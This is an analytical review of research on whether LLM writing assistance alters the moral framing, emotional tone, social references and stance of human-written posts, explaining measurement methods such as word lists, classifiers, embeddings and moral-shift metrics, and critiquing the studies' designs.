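# Whether AI writing assistance changes the moral and social content of what people write

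## What writing assistance does to a text and how changes are measured

AI writing assistance is the use of a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can write and rewrite text on request, to correct, rephrase or extend something a person has already written. People use it on emails, essays, reviews and social media posts, and they usually expect the wording to change and the message to stay the same. Researchers test that expectation by running human texts through LLMs and comparing the results with the originals. Some find the meaning largely intact, while others find it altered. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what they asked the model to do and how they compared the texts.

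Here is an invented post of forty words, typos included:

> my brother got fired for staying home with our sick mom. he gave them nine years and they dumped him over two days. its cruel and its not fair. we need a law so bosses cant do this to families

A light edit, meaning a request to fix only grammar or necessary errors, should return the same forty words with capitals, a comma and some apostrophes. A rephrasing, a request to say the same thing in other words, leaves the model free to restructure the text. It might produce this (also invented):

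> My brother lost his job after nine years of service because he took two days of caregiving leave. Employees deserve legal protection in such situations.

The facts survive, more or less. The mother has gone, and so have "we", "cruel" and "not fair". An expansion adds material the writer never supplied. It might tidy the original forty words and then append:

> At the same time, small businesses need flexibility, and any new rule should balance the interests of workers and employers.

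The writer wanted a law. A reader of the longer post would probably take the writer for someone who wants a compromise.

Real requests don't fit these labels neatly. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a writer's personality and politics remain detectable after rewriting. Their grammar prompt asked for "the best syntax and grammar and other revisions that are necessary", which many people would read as a request for proofreading. One student had written about rain "for the past 10 days" and about feeling "a little relieved and tired". The rewrite changed these phrases to "for the past few days" and "a mixture of relief and fatigue", losing the exact number of days.

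### Four things that can change while the topic stays the same

All the versions of the invented post share one topic, a dismissal over time off for a sick parent. Moral framing is the set of moral concerns a text appeals to. The original writer appealed to compassion ("cruel") and justice ("not fair"), while the rephrasing keeps only a mild notion of what employees deserve. Social references are words about other people, groups and relationships, such as "brother", "mom", "families" and "we". Emotional tone covers both particular emotions, such as anger, and sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text is overall. Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral on a stated proposal, here that there should be a law.

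A text's stance can change separately from its framing, references and tone. The rephrasing changed the framing, references and tone but not the stance. The sentence added in the expansion mainly changed the stance.

Tone and stance are the easiest pair to confuse. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, describe a tweet that praises Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate. Its language is positive, but readers infer that the writer opposes Donald Trump. In the test set of *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), 80% of texts in favour of something contained more positive than negative words, but only 41% of texts against something contained more negative than positive words. People often argue against things in pleasant language, so a measure of sentiment cannot replace a measure of stance.

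Stance is also hard for people to label. Mohammad's team had at least eight respondents read each tweet, and on average 73% of them agreed with the most common answer. The team set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% agreed. Some apparent changes of stance after editing will come from texts whose stance was never clear.

### The five moral foundations

Most work on moral framing uses moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. In their account, moral judgment rests on a few basic concerns, each with an opposite. The examples below paraphrase sample posts in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025).

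| Foundation | Opposite | A post that appeals to it |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | It is heartbreaking to see children taken from their families at the border |
| Fairness | Cheating | Everyone should get the same health care whatever they earn |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Stand by the troops, who give up everything for us |
| Authority | Subversion | Respect your elders and the traditions that built this country |
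| Purity (or sanctity) | Degradation | Marriage is sacred and secular culture corrupts it |

Psychologists dispute the theory. One of its best-known claims is that liberals and conservatives rely on different foundations. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013) argued the opposite in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, based on people's judgments of influential figures. Others doubt that the list of foundations is complete. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) draw on a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which has seven domains, including duties to kin, heroism and respect for property. None of those three has its own foundation in the table. The invented post is mainly about a duty to kin, since the brother missed work to look after his mother. Researchers using the five foundations have to count that duty as care or miss it,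 and if a rewrite removes it, they may record no moral change.

### Word lists

The oldest tool is the word-list measure, which is the percentage of a text's words that appear in a list for some category. The standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has over 100 built-in lists and reports this percentage for each. In the example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0%. The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 has ten lists, a virtue list and a vice list for each of five moral foundations. The NRC Emotion Lexicon also has ten categories, eight for emotions such as anger, fear and joy and two for positive and negative words in general. Sourati and colleagues used all three tools in *Secret Keepers*.

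A score is easy to work out by hand. Take a list of family words that includes "brother", "mom" and "families". The original post contains all three among its forty words:

3 ÷ 40 = 7.5%

The rephrased version has 25 words, and "brother" is the only match:

1 ÷ 25 = 4.0%

So rephrasing lowered the family score by 3.5 percentage points. The expanded version keeps every family word and adds twenty words about business:

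3 ÷ 60 = 5.0%

This score has fallen too, by 2.5 points, although every relative is still mentioned. Lengthening a text lowers the share of every category that gains no words, so it helps to look at raw counts as well as shares whenever a model changes a text's length.

Word lists ignore context. A program that counts words for fairness as a virtue scores "not fair" the same way as "fair". This is a minor problem if the researcher only wants to know whether fairness comes up, but a serious one if the researcher wants to tell virtue from vice. Irony causes similar errors. One tweet in a standard stance collection calls it "a delight" to see macho men scuttle away when a feminist walks in, and a list of joy words counts "delight" as joy without detecting the mockery. The lists also reflect the judgment of whoever made them. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*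 points out that a small group of experts built the original moral dictionary, and that every word in it either belongs to a category or doesn't, with no degrees of membership.

LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument" but argue that its errors average out over many words, since someone who writes "mad" to mean "in love" will probably use other happy words too. They advise some scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, which includes many social media posts. In a forty-word post, one word changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. Their argument also assumes that the errors are random. If a model regularly replaces a listed word with an unlisted synonym, scores will drop across all the affected texts, and collecting more data will not correct this.

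### Trained classifiers and language models as judges

To build a trained classifier, researchers adjust a model until its output matches the labels that people have given to a set of texts by hand. They then apply the model to new texts, and it gives each one a score between 0 and 1 in each category. Because the model processes whole sentences, it can detect a moral concern that no word on a word list expresses.

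Automated moral scoring can also be wrong much of the time. In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) asked twelve language models to revise, rewrite or continue tweets, Reddit posts and news text. They first checked four moral scoring tools against 80,700 texts in which human annotators had found at least one moral foundation. The classifier they chose matched the human labels on 10,490 texts, about 13%. A tool built on a moral word list with graded strengths matched 1,199. A match required agreement on five yes-or-no labels at once, which is a strict test, but these rates are still low for a tool that has to detect small changes.

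Classifiers do worst on kinds of text they were not trained on. Fu and Rizoiu compare tools by AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random text with a given moral concern above a random text without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One classifier trained partly on tweets reaches 0.89 on tweets and 0.70 on statements of everyday social norms. A tweet that a language model has polished may no longer look much like the raw tweets in the training data, so its score can change because the style is unfamiliar, even if the moral content is the same. Stance classifiers have a related weakness. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, adding negative words to a text in favour of something pushed the models toward classifying it as opposed, so an edit that changes only the tone can look like a change of stance.

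The alternative is to ask a language model for the label directly. *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Open-Sourced Large Language Models for Stance Classification* (2023) includes a typical prompt. It contains a definition of stance and five posts with their correct labels, including the ironic tweet about the feminist, followed by a new post and a target such as "Legalization of Abortion". The model is asked to answer with a single word: for, against, neutral or unrelated. This method needs no training data, and a capable model should handle negation and irony far better than a word count.

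Language models have a mixed published record as judges of moral content. Skórski and Landowska found that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 68% of the tweets that human annotators had marked for loyalty and GPT-4o-mini missed 88%, while a purpose-trained classifier missed 27%. The two language models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably better. The study also counted a tweet as loyalty if any one annotator saw loyalty in it, so a judge with a stricter definition will be scored as missing many of those tweets. In Fu and Rizoiu's comparison on short descriptions of moral violations, a prompted system reached an AUC of 0.96, while the trained classifier, which had scored 0.89 on tweets, reached 0.81. Even a good judge may share blind spots with the editor when the same model, or a closely related one, does both jobs.

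### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two such vectors *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

Researchers often check that a rewrite kept the meaning by measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of its rewrites scored above 0.95, and concludes that the core content survived.

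Embeddings mostly track topic. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, explain that the two sentences in their title get a high similarity score, and that standard embeddings group tweets for and against abortion rights together. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a true paraphrase and with its negation. In eight of nine embedding models, the negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was, with similarity scores of 0.96 and 0.88 in one case, and the ninth model gave a tie. Even among sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the negated sentence was closer than the genuine match about 23% of the time.

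A negation affects the similarity score even less in a long text, because one "not" is a small part of it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two harmless words and have a similarity score of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. Changing "we need a law" to "we don't need a law" in the invented post would probably leave the similarity high.

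Cao did not test the embedding model that Sourati and colleagues used, so the 0.95 figure may be somewhat more informative than these examples suggest, but it can still rule out only large changes of content. Sourati and colleagues also ran a human check, in which four of them compared twenty originals with their rewrites and rated them almost identical, at 2.97 out of 3. The texts came from a Reddit forum for short fiction, where posts seldom take a stance that a rewrite could reverse.

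### Comparing each text with its own edit

Nearly all of this research relies on a paired design, which compares each original text with its edited version. If *o* is the score of an original and *e* the score of its edit, researchers measure the average of *e* − *o* over all the texts. Differences between writers and topics cancel out because each text is compared with its own edited version. If edits raise some scores and lower others by as much, the average stays near zero. A directional shift moves many different texts the same way, so it does not average out. It is the most worrying kind of change for anyone who combines thousands of posts to gauge opinion.

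Sourati and colleagues argue that such a design needs no separate control group, since each original serves as its own baseline. That baseline is enough to show that the text changed, but not that the change is specific to the model, because any editor changes a text. A human copyeditor told to make the invented post clearer might also cut "mom" and "cruel". To separate the model's effect from that of editing in general, researchers need to give human editors the same texts and the same instruction. If model edits lowered the family score by 3 points on average and human edits lowered it by 2.5, editing in general would account for 2.5 points of the shift and the model for the remaining half point. Someone comparing model-edited posts with older, unedited ones would still need to account for the full 3 points.

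### Losses that come from the choice of texts

A recurring problem in these experiments is that researchers keep only the original texts that a classifier labeled correctly, which makes almost any rewriting seem to lose information. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 original texts correctly, and a harmless rewording changes enough borderline cases that 60 correct labels become wrong and 60 wrong labels become right. Accuracy over the whole set stays at 70%, and no information is lost. If the researchers had kept only the 700 correctly labeled texts, accuracy would fall from 100% to 91% (640 of 700), because the 60 texts whose labels became correct would have been excluded and could not offset the 60 that became wrong.

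The clearest case is Greco and colleagues, who kept only the 10,490 moral texts on which their classifier agreed with the human annotators, and added an equal number that both had marked as non-moral. This was a sensible way to get scores that people would endorse, but a text that starts with no detectable moral content can only stay that way or gain some. In *The Shrinking Landscape*, the analysis of which way predictions about a writer moved also starts from correctly classified originals. *Secret Keepers* has a milder version of the problem because it kept only the classifier runs that beat chance on the originals, and a run that did so by luck will tend to score closer to chance on any new text.

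Researchers can avoid this artificial loss by choosing texts by human labels alone. They can also control for it by passing human-edited versions through the same filter. The loss then affects both sets about equally, so the difference between them is still meaningful. Accuracy on rewritten text may also drop simply because the classifier learned its cues from unedited writing. Training a new classifier on the rewritten texts would show whether the information is gone or has only taken another form.

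### Why edits might lean the same way

Researchers usually attribute directional shifts to how developers train language models. Sourati and colleagues describe two stages. Developers first train the model to predict the most likely continuation of existing text, which favours common phrasing. They then adjust its output toward the preferences of a limited group of human raters, so it reflects those raters' sense of good writing.

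No experiment has isolated these explanations, though they should affect texts somewhat differently. A pull toward common wording should move unusual texts toward the middle from both sides, whereas the preferences of a particular group of raters should push even middling texts in one direction. Greco and colleagues included four models from which developers had removed the mechanism for refusing requests, but removing it leaves most of the preference training in place. A proper test would need models that differ only in who rated their output, all editing the same texts.

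## Emotional tone in rephrased tweets and reviews

Researchers have reported a directional shift most often in emotional tone. In February 2025 Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal published an experiment in *PNAS Nexus* in which language models rephrased 50,000 tweets about climate change. The team scored the original and rephrased tweets with automatic sentiment tools, and the rephrased versions scored closer to neutral. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, this happened with every model and prompt the team tried, including prompts to preserve the original sentiment.

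In October 2023, IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* (2023) covered what seems to be an earlier version of the study, in which GPT-4 did the rephrasing. Eshghi explains in Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment* that positive and negative tweets both moved toward neutral, but the negative ones moved further. The average tweet therefore became more positive. In an invented example, two tweets that score +0.6 and −0.6 might score +0.5 and −0.3 after rephrasing. Both are closer to zero, but their average has risen from 0 to +0.1.

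How large was the shift? Neither ScienceBlog nor the business school gives a figure. ScienceBlog does report that the shift was statistically significant, but with 50,000 pairs almost any shift would be. Suppose the change in score varied between tweets with a standard deviation of 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. The standard error of the average change would then be

0.4 ÷ √50,000 ≈ 0.0018

and an average shift of 0.004 would pass the usual significance test, though no reader could notice it. The agreement between models and prompts is more persuasive, but it is evidence about the direction of the shift and not its size.

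Noise in the sentiment scores could also make strongly emotional tweets appear to become milder. A tweet with an extreme score often has it partly by chance, so even a rewording that preserves the tone will tend to bring the score back toward the middle. For the same reason, some tweets that scored near zero will move outward. If noise were the only cause, the spread of scores across the whole collection would stay about the same. Eshghi reports that the variation in sentiment fell, which suggests that the rephrasing did compress the scores.

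The team ran the same comparison on Amazon product reviews and found a similar shift toward a neutral tone. They also repeated earlier research on public sentiment about climate change, using rephrased tweets in place of the originals, and got "notably different results", according to ScienceBlog. Repeating a study is a more practical test than comparing average scores, because whether a small shift changes the findings depends on the research question.

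### Whether the feeling is lost or only the informal style

The 2023 version of the study used VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for Sentiment Reasoning), a word list with some rules attached. Each word on the list has a rating from −4 to +4. The program adds up the ratings of the words it finds, adjusts for negation, capital letters and exclamation marks, and converts the total *x* to a score between −1 and 1:

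score = *x* ÷ √(*x*² + 15)

In the invented tweet "The climate news is BAD!!!", the word "bad" has a rating of −2.5. The capitals strengthen it by 0.733 and each exclamation mark by 0.292, giving a total of −4.109 and a score of −0.73. A light edit might return "The climate news is bad.", which has a total of −2.5 and a score of −0.54. This edit keeps every word but removes about a quarter of the measured negativity.

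Some of the emotional loss that VADER records is real, since people who type three exclamation marks generally want to sound more upset than people who type a full stop. But polished prose can also sound upset through a blunt short sentence or a well-chosen detail, and VADER doesn't score either. It could therefore record a loss when a rewrite has kept the feeling but expressed it through phrasing instead of punctuation.

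VADER adds up word ratings, so positive and negative words also cancel each other out. A text can gain emotional words of both kinds and still score as neutral, so a move toward neutral doesn't prove that emotional words were removed.

The result on Amazon reviews is some evidence against the idea that the whole effect comes from tidying up informal writing. Reviews are usually closer to standard prose than tweets are, so a model has less slang and shouting to remove, and the shift should be clearly smaller if tidying were the full explanation. ScienceBlog calls the effects similar, but without numbers it is hard to know how similar.

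Models also write mildly when they are not rephrasing a draft. Xu, Zhu and colleagues gave climate discussions from Twitter and Reddit to four models (Gemma, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude) and had them continue or answer the posts. All four toned down negative emotion, often to neutral and sometimes to positive. So models seem to write mildly in general, and this probably affects their rephrasing to some extent. However, comparing polished model text with informal human posts has the same measurement problem as the tweet study.

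A better test would be to show people the originals and the rewrites without saying which is which, and ask how angry or worried the writer sounds. Human editors' rephrasings of the same tweets would again be the natural control. The test would most likely show that the rewrites do lose feeling, but less than the tools' scores suggest.

One of the remedies that Wang's team tested was to estimate the sentiment of the original from the rephrased text, using a model trained on pairs of the two. ScienceBlog reports that this worked. If so, the rephrased tweets still carry a good deal of information about how strongly the originals were worded, and the angriest tweets are probably still recognisable as the angriest, even though the range of sentiment is narrower. To use this correction, an analyst has to know which posts a model has rephrased, because applying it to posts that people wrote unaided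 would exaggerate their feelings.

The other remedy is to fine-tune the language model (train it further on selected examples) so that its rewrites keep more of the original sentiment. ScienceBlog describes the results as promising. This would fix the problem at its source, but analysts would depend on the companies that supply writing tools to adopt it.

### Simplified Reddit comments

A study of text simplification gives more detail, with examples that let readers check the scores against the texts. In *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs*, Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan (2026) had GPT-4o simplify 4,947 Reddit comments for people with learning disabilities. They instructed the model to preserve the emotion and not to "soften or exaggerate" it, but also to make feelings "clear and simple", which is a slightly different aim.

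The team trained a classifier to sort comments into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral, and applied it to both versions of each comment. The label stayed the same for 3,588 comments, or 72.5%. Joy and surprise were the most stable. Labels of anger, disgust and neutral changed more often, and the team found that weak or ambiguous emotions shifted most easily.

That last finding is partly an artifact of the method. A classifier that has to choose one label can change its answer after a tiny edit if two labels were nearly tied, so a changed label may reflect a large change to a text with a clear emotion or a trivial change to an ambiguous one. The researchers argue that their classifier's errors should affect both versions alike. This is reasonable for consistent errors, such as detecting fear too often, but it doesn't address near-ties.

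A comparison with human labels avoids some of this difficulty. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 71% of unedited test comments. After simplification, its labels matched the annotators' labels for the originals only 59% of the time. Random changes in borderline cases should largely cancel out, so the 12-point drop suggests a more systematic cause. Simplification may have changed the emotion, or the classifier may work poorly on simplified prose. Bezobrazova and colleagues trust this comparison less than the 72.5% figure because the annotators never saw the simplified versions.

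The examples show rephrasing both adding and removing negative emotion. "It's how the government treats them" became "The government treats them badly", and the label changed from neutral to sadness. The original may well have been a complaint, but the writer hadn't said so. In another case, GPT-4o kept "I miss you" and added "and I feel sad". A remark about a "hot take" and a "quality shit post", which annotators had labelled as anger, became a cheerful compliment about a "great funny post". This case is less clear because the model may have read "shit post" as internet slang for a deliberately silly post, but the rephrasing still lost whatever sarcasm the annotators had picked up.

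Of the original comments, 314 contained swear words or other sensitive terms, compared with only 31 of the simplified ones. The number of emojis rose from 164 to 696 and hashtags from 12 to 706, although the prompt had not asked for new ones. GPT-4o replaced the writers' own signs of emotion with different ones. A reader would get the impression of a different person, even though a sentiment tool might measure little overall change.

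The researchers also read fifty pairs themselves. They judged that the meaning had stayed the same in 24 and changed in 13, and they were uncertain about the other 13. The emotion had stayed the same in 33 pairs, but the meaning had clearly done so in only 17 of those, so unchanged emotion is not a reliable sign of unchanged meaning.

Other models behaved differently on a small, hand-picked set of posts. ChatGPT 5 added an explicit first-person feeling to 58.3% of them. DeepSeek V3.2 described the post instead of rewriting it in 37% of cases, with openings such as "They are saying". In the worst example, ChatGPT rewrote a three-word racist insult about a "brown woman" as a report that other people were insulting her, followed by "I feel angry and upset." Anyone who read only the new version would think the writer was angry on the woman's behalf.

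Neutral comments gained feeling in the simplification study, while emotional tweets lost it in the tweet study. The prompts may explain the difference, since Wang's team asked for a rephrasing and the simplification prompt asked the model to make feelings clear. In both studies, the models toned down harsh language.

### Rewriting meant to reduce hostility

In *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) propose deliberately softening abusive posts so that readers see only a gentler version. They had Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, rewrite 15,383 posts from a hate speech collection and 15,294 from a collection of toxic comments. It rewrote each post in the four styles that the Windows Notepad app offers, which are formal, casual, inspirational and humorous. The emotion label assigned by a classifier changed for between 57% and 76% of posts, depending on the style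 and the collection. The inspirational style had the strongest effect. Of 6,529 hate speech posts that the classifier had labelled as angry, it labelled 5,146 as happy after the rewrite.

These figures should be discounted heavily, because the classifier had already labelled 6,166 of the hate speech posts, about 40% of the collection, as happy before any rewriting. One reason is that its "happiness" category includes approval, desire and amusement, which all appear in hateful posts. The researchers also left out a neutral category, which would probably have fit many of the rewrites, so the classifier had to assign some other emotion to a post once its anger was removed.

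In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) asked whether a platform that wants less toxic content would distort public discussion less by rephrasing toxic posts or by deleting them. They used 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US Twitter users and scored each tweet's toxicity with Google's Perspective tool. The score is roughly the share of users who would call the tweet toxic.

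To measure distortion, they gave every tweet an embedding of 768 numbers and treated the whole collection as a cloud of points. The cloud has a centre, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the points spread and in which directions. Moderation turns the original cloud (μ₁, Σ₁) into a new one (μ₂, Σ₂). The Bhattacharyya distance measures how far the two clouds differ:

distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ ÷ √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

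Here Σ without a number is the average of the two covariance matrices. The part before the plus sign grows when the centre moves, and the part after it grows when the spread changes. Two identical clouds have a distance of zero. In a single dimension, if the centre stays put and the variance falls from 1 to 0.8, the distance is

½ ln [0.9 ÷ √(1 × 0.8)] ≈ 0.003

This is tiny, but small changes can add up over 768 dimensions.

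Deleting all tweets with a toxicity score above 0.8 removed 3% of the collection and produced a distance of about 0.07. Deleting the same number of tweets at random had practically no effect. When the team sorted the tweets into 67 topics and deleted topics at random, they had to delete four, containing about 6% of all tweets, to produce as much distortion as deleting the toxic 3%. The change in spread accounted for 96% of the increase. Deletion mostly removed unusual tweets and left a less varied discussion.

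GPT-4o-mini then rephrased the tweets with toxicity scores above 0.5, which lowered their average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26. Replacing the originals with the rephrased versions distorted the collection less than deleting the originals did. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the topics of toxic tweets. Insults aimed at politicians are the most affected topic, but tweets about racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter are also more likely than most to be toxic. Deleting toxic tweets therefore removes a disproportionate share of the tweets on these topics, while rephrasing keeps the topics represented in the collection.

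The loss of rude words, which few people would mind, accounts for only part of the distortion caused by deleting toxic tweets. To remove the effect of toxicity, the team compared toxic tweets with their rephrased versions, found the ten main directions in which the embeddings differed, and removed those directions from the data. Deleting the toxic tweets still distorted the collection, though somewhat less.

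Rephrasing has less advantage over deletion when a tweet contains little besides an insult. When only the most toxic tweets were affected, rephrasing distorted the collection about as much as deletion. The advantage of rephrasing grew as the toxicity threshold fell to include tweets that made some point in harsh language. It was also smaller in topics where toxic language is common and closely tied to the topic's vocabulary.

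This evidence concerns what people are talking about more than which side they take. The rephrased tweets had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but a sentence and its negation can also score that high. The published examples are more informative about stance, and they are mixed. One writer swore at the 60 million "so-called Americans" who voted the other way. The rewrite, "I strongly disagree with you", is milder but takes the same side. Another tweet accused the prophet Muhammad of specific crimes. The rewrite replaced the accusation with a remark that people have described him "in various ways, including controversial ones", which could reasonably be classified as neutral.

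In the oddest case, a Twitter user proposed putting "all Obamas people" on an island together and listed them with obvious contempt, including "uneducated birth control women". GPT-4o-mini replaced the list with respectful terms but kept the ending, "Wow! What an island!", which could then pass for enthusiasm. The embedding should barely change because the tweet is still about the same groups, but a reader could easily mistake the writer for an Obama supporter.

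This may be acceptable to a moderator, since the alternative is to delete the tweet. For someone counting opinions, it could be worse than deletion, because the rewritten tweet is counted under the writer's name with a view the writer may not hold.

It probably matters whether the writer or the platform makes the final decision to use a rewrite. Habibi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues as evidence that rephrasing can help people communicate across party lines. People can communicate more easily without giving up their positions, and a writer who sees a suggested rewrite before sending it can reject one that concedes too much. A platform that makes the change automatically removes that check, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that users might find the practice intrusive or manipulative.

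## Moral concerns in revised tweets, Reddit posts and news

Harsh language often carries a moral accusation, so a model that tones down a text might also weaken its moral content. Greco and colleagues tested this most directly, scoring moral content before and after twelve models edited the same texts. With a plain request to revise or rewrite, the average amount of moral expression hardly changed, while the balance between different moral concerns seemed to change more. The finding about the amount looks fairly solid, at least as an average, but the evidence for a change in balance is weaker than it first appears.

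The team used 20,980 texts from five collections that people had annotated for moral foundations. One collection holds tweets about events such as the Baltimore protests and Hurricane Sandy, another holds Reddit posts about politics and everyday moral life, and the other three hold news. The annotators found moral content in half of the texts, and 60% of those came from news. Greco and colleagues describe one of the news collections as 12,355 articles, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues, who created it for *MOKA*, annotated only 474 articles.

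All twelve models were small, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, and free to download at the end of 2024. Each received the prompt "Please, revise the following text", or the same prompt with "rewrite" or "continue" as the verb. The paper describes revising as correcting errors and awkward phrasing, and rewriting as restructuring the content. The prompts don't include these descriptions, so the request to revise didn't limit the models to light edits.

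The classifier ME2-BERT then scored both the original and the new version from 0 to 1 on each of the five foundations. The team ran the models at low and high randomness settings, and the results differed little.

### How much morality and which kind

An edit can change how strongly a text appeals to morality and which moral concern it appeals to. "It is cruel to fire a man for nursing his mother" and "It is unfair to fire a man who gave you nine years" appeal to morality about equally strongly, but the first is mainly about care and the second about fairness. Greco and colleagues measured these two kinds of change separately.

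The vertical shift measures the amount. It is the average signed change across the five foundations, after an adjustment φ to each score:

vertical shift = ⅕ Σ [φ(edited score) − φ(original score)]

φ(*x*) = *x* + 0.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*x* − 0.5)))

The adjustment gives more weight to changes near 0.5, the score above which the team counts a foundation as present. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as 0.43, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as only 0.25. If one foundation's score rises from 0 to 1 and the others don't change, the vertical shift is about 0.30.

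The horizontal shift measures the balance. It ranks the five foundations by score before and after editing. Five foundations make ten pairs, and the horizontal shift is the share of those pairs whose order has reversed:

horizontal shift = reversed pairs ÷ 10

Suppose an edit swaps the scores for care and fairness:

| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
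| Edited | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The vertical shift is 0 because the same five numbers remain, in a different order. The horizontal shift is 0.1, near the bottom of its scale, because only care and fairness have switched places. Both values are this low even though an appeal to compassion has become an appeal to justice.

If the edit instead leaves care and fairness unchanged and swaps the scores for loyalty (0.1) and purity (0.05), the two measures are again 0 and 0.1, but no reader would notice the change. So a horizontal shift of 0.1 can mean either that a text's main moral concern has changed or that two barely detectable concerns have swapped scores.

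### Results for plain requests

The table shows the range across the twelve models, with each model's results averaged over the collections. The last three rows come from a second experiment, in which the team asked the models to emphasise any moral content they detected.

| Request | Vertical shift | Horizontal shift |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | −0.03 to 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Rewrite | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
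| Continue | 0.22 to 0.45 | 0.28 to 0.31 |
| Revise and emphasise morality | 0.18 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| Rewrite and emphasise morality | 0.19 to 0.72 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Continue and emphasise morality | 0.09 to 1.11 | 0.29 to 0.37 |

The vertical shifts for plain revising and rewriting are small. The largest, 0.049 for the model Aya, is what you would get if one text in six gained a whole foundation and the rest stayed the same. The shifts lean slightly towards more moral expression, since they were positive for ten of the twelve models when revising and eleven when rewriting. The only exceptions were the two versions of Microsoft's Phi.

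These are signed averages, though, so gains in some posts cancel out losses in others. A writer whose post lost its moral force would mind, even if someone adding up thousands of posts may not. The paper doesn't report the average absolute change, which would show how common such losses are.

Continuing a text had a much larger effect. A shift of 0.22 to 0.45 is equivalent to each text gaining 0.75 to 1.5 moral foundations. The models usually strengthened the leading concern and brought the weaker ones closer to it. Any continuation should produce some of this shift, because new sentences give the classifier more text in which to find a moral concern. People asked to continue the same tweets might well have added moral content too.

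The non-moral texts show the same contrast between editing and adding. Revising or rewriting them introduced no particular moral content, but continuing them did, mostly about authority and loyalty. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations with AI assistants. The assistants used more language from all five moral foundations than the users did, with the biggest gaps for loyalty and authority, whereas two people talking to each other used nearly equal amounts.

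Models may default to language about rules and solidarity when they generate new prose. The topics could also explain part of the result for continued texts, since a story about a protest or an election naturally goes on to mention police, officials and allegiances.

### Reordering among scores near zero

The horizontal shifts for revising and rewriting look more worrying than the vertical ones, but noise could account for most of them. Take a text with one strong moral concern and four scores near zero. Suppose that editing always keeps the strong concern on top and that the other four end up in random order. Those four make six pairs, and on average half of them will reverse:

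3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

The averages for plain revising and rewriting are all below this figure, and those for continuing are close to it. These results are therefore possible even if no text's main moral concern changed.

Rewriting produced a larger horizontal shift than revising in eleven of the twelve models. This could be because rewriting changes which concerns a text expresses, but it could also be noise, since edits that change more words cause more random variation in the low scores.

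Some of the paper's charts support the explanation that the changes are noise. They group texts by leading foundation (for example, news texts in which care scored highest) and compare the average scores before and after editing. Greco and colleagues found no significant shifts in these groups for revising and rewriting. If one in five of the care texts had changed as the worked example did, the average care score would have dropped by 0.1 and the average fairness score would have risen by 0.1. The charts cover only a few combinations of model and collection, but they suggest that the leading foundation usually stays the same.

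A more useful number would be how often the highest-scoring foundation changes among texts where it had a clear lead. The team could calculate this from its existing scores.

Selecting texts on which the classifier agreed with the annotators probably inflates the horizontal shift as well. Every foundation the annotators had marked started above 0.5 and every other one started below it, so random changes in the scores could only reduce that agreement. The effect on the vertical shift is harder to predict, because moral texts would tend to lose some of their score and non-moral texts would tend to gain some.

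Both measures also miss some changes that readers would care about. ME2-BERT gives a single score for care and harm together, so a text condemning cruelty and a text praising kindness can score the same. "Protect unborn children" and "Protect women from dangerous abortions" both appeal to care, so an edit that turned one into the other might produce no shift on either measure.

### Requests to emphasise morality

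The prompt in the second experiment instructed models to make any moral content they detected more explicit, and to return the text unchanged if they detected none. Vertical shifts rose sharply, as the table shows, and news texts were affected more than social media posts. The models also added moral content extensively to texts that the annotators had marked as neutral. Either they detected moral content where the annotators had found none, or they did not follow the instruction to return such texts unchanged.

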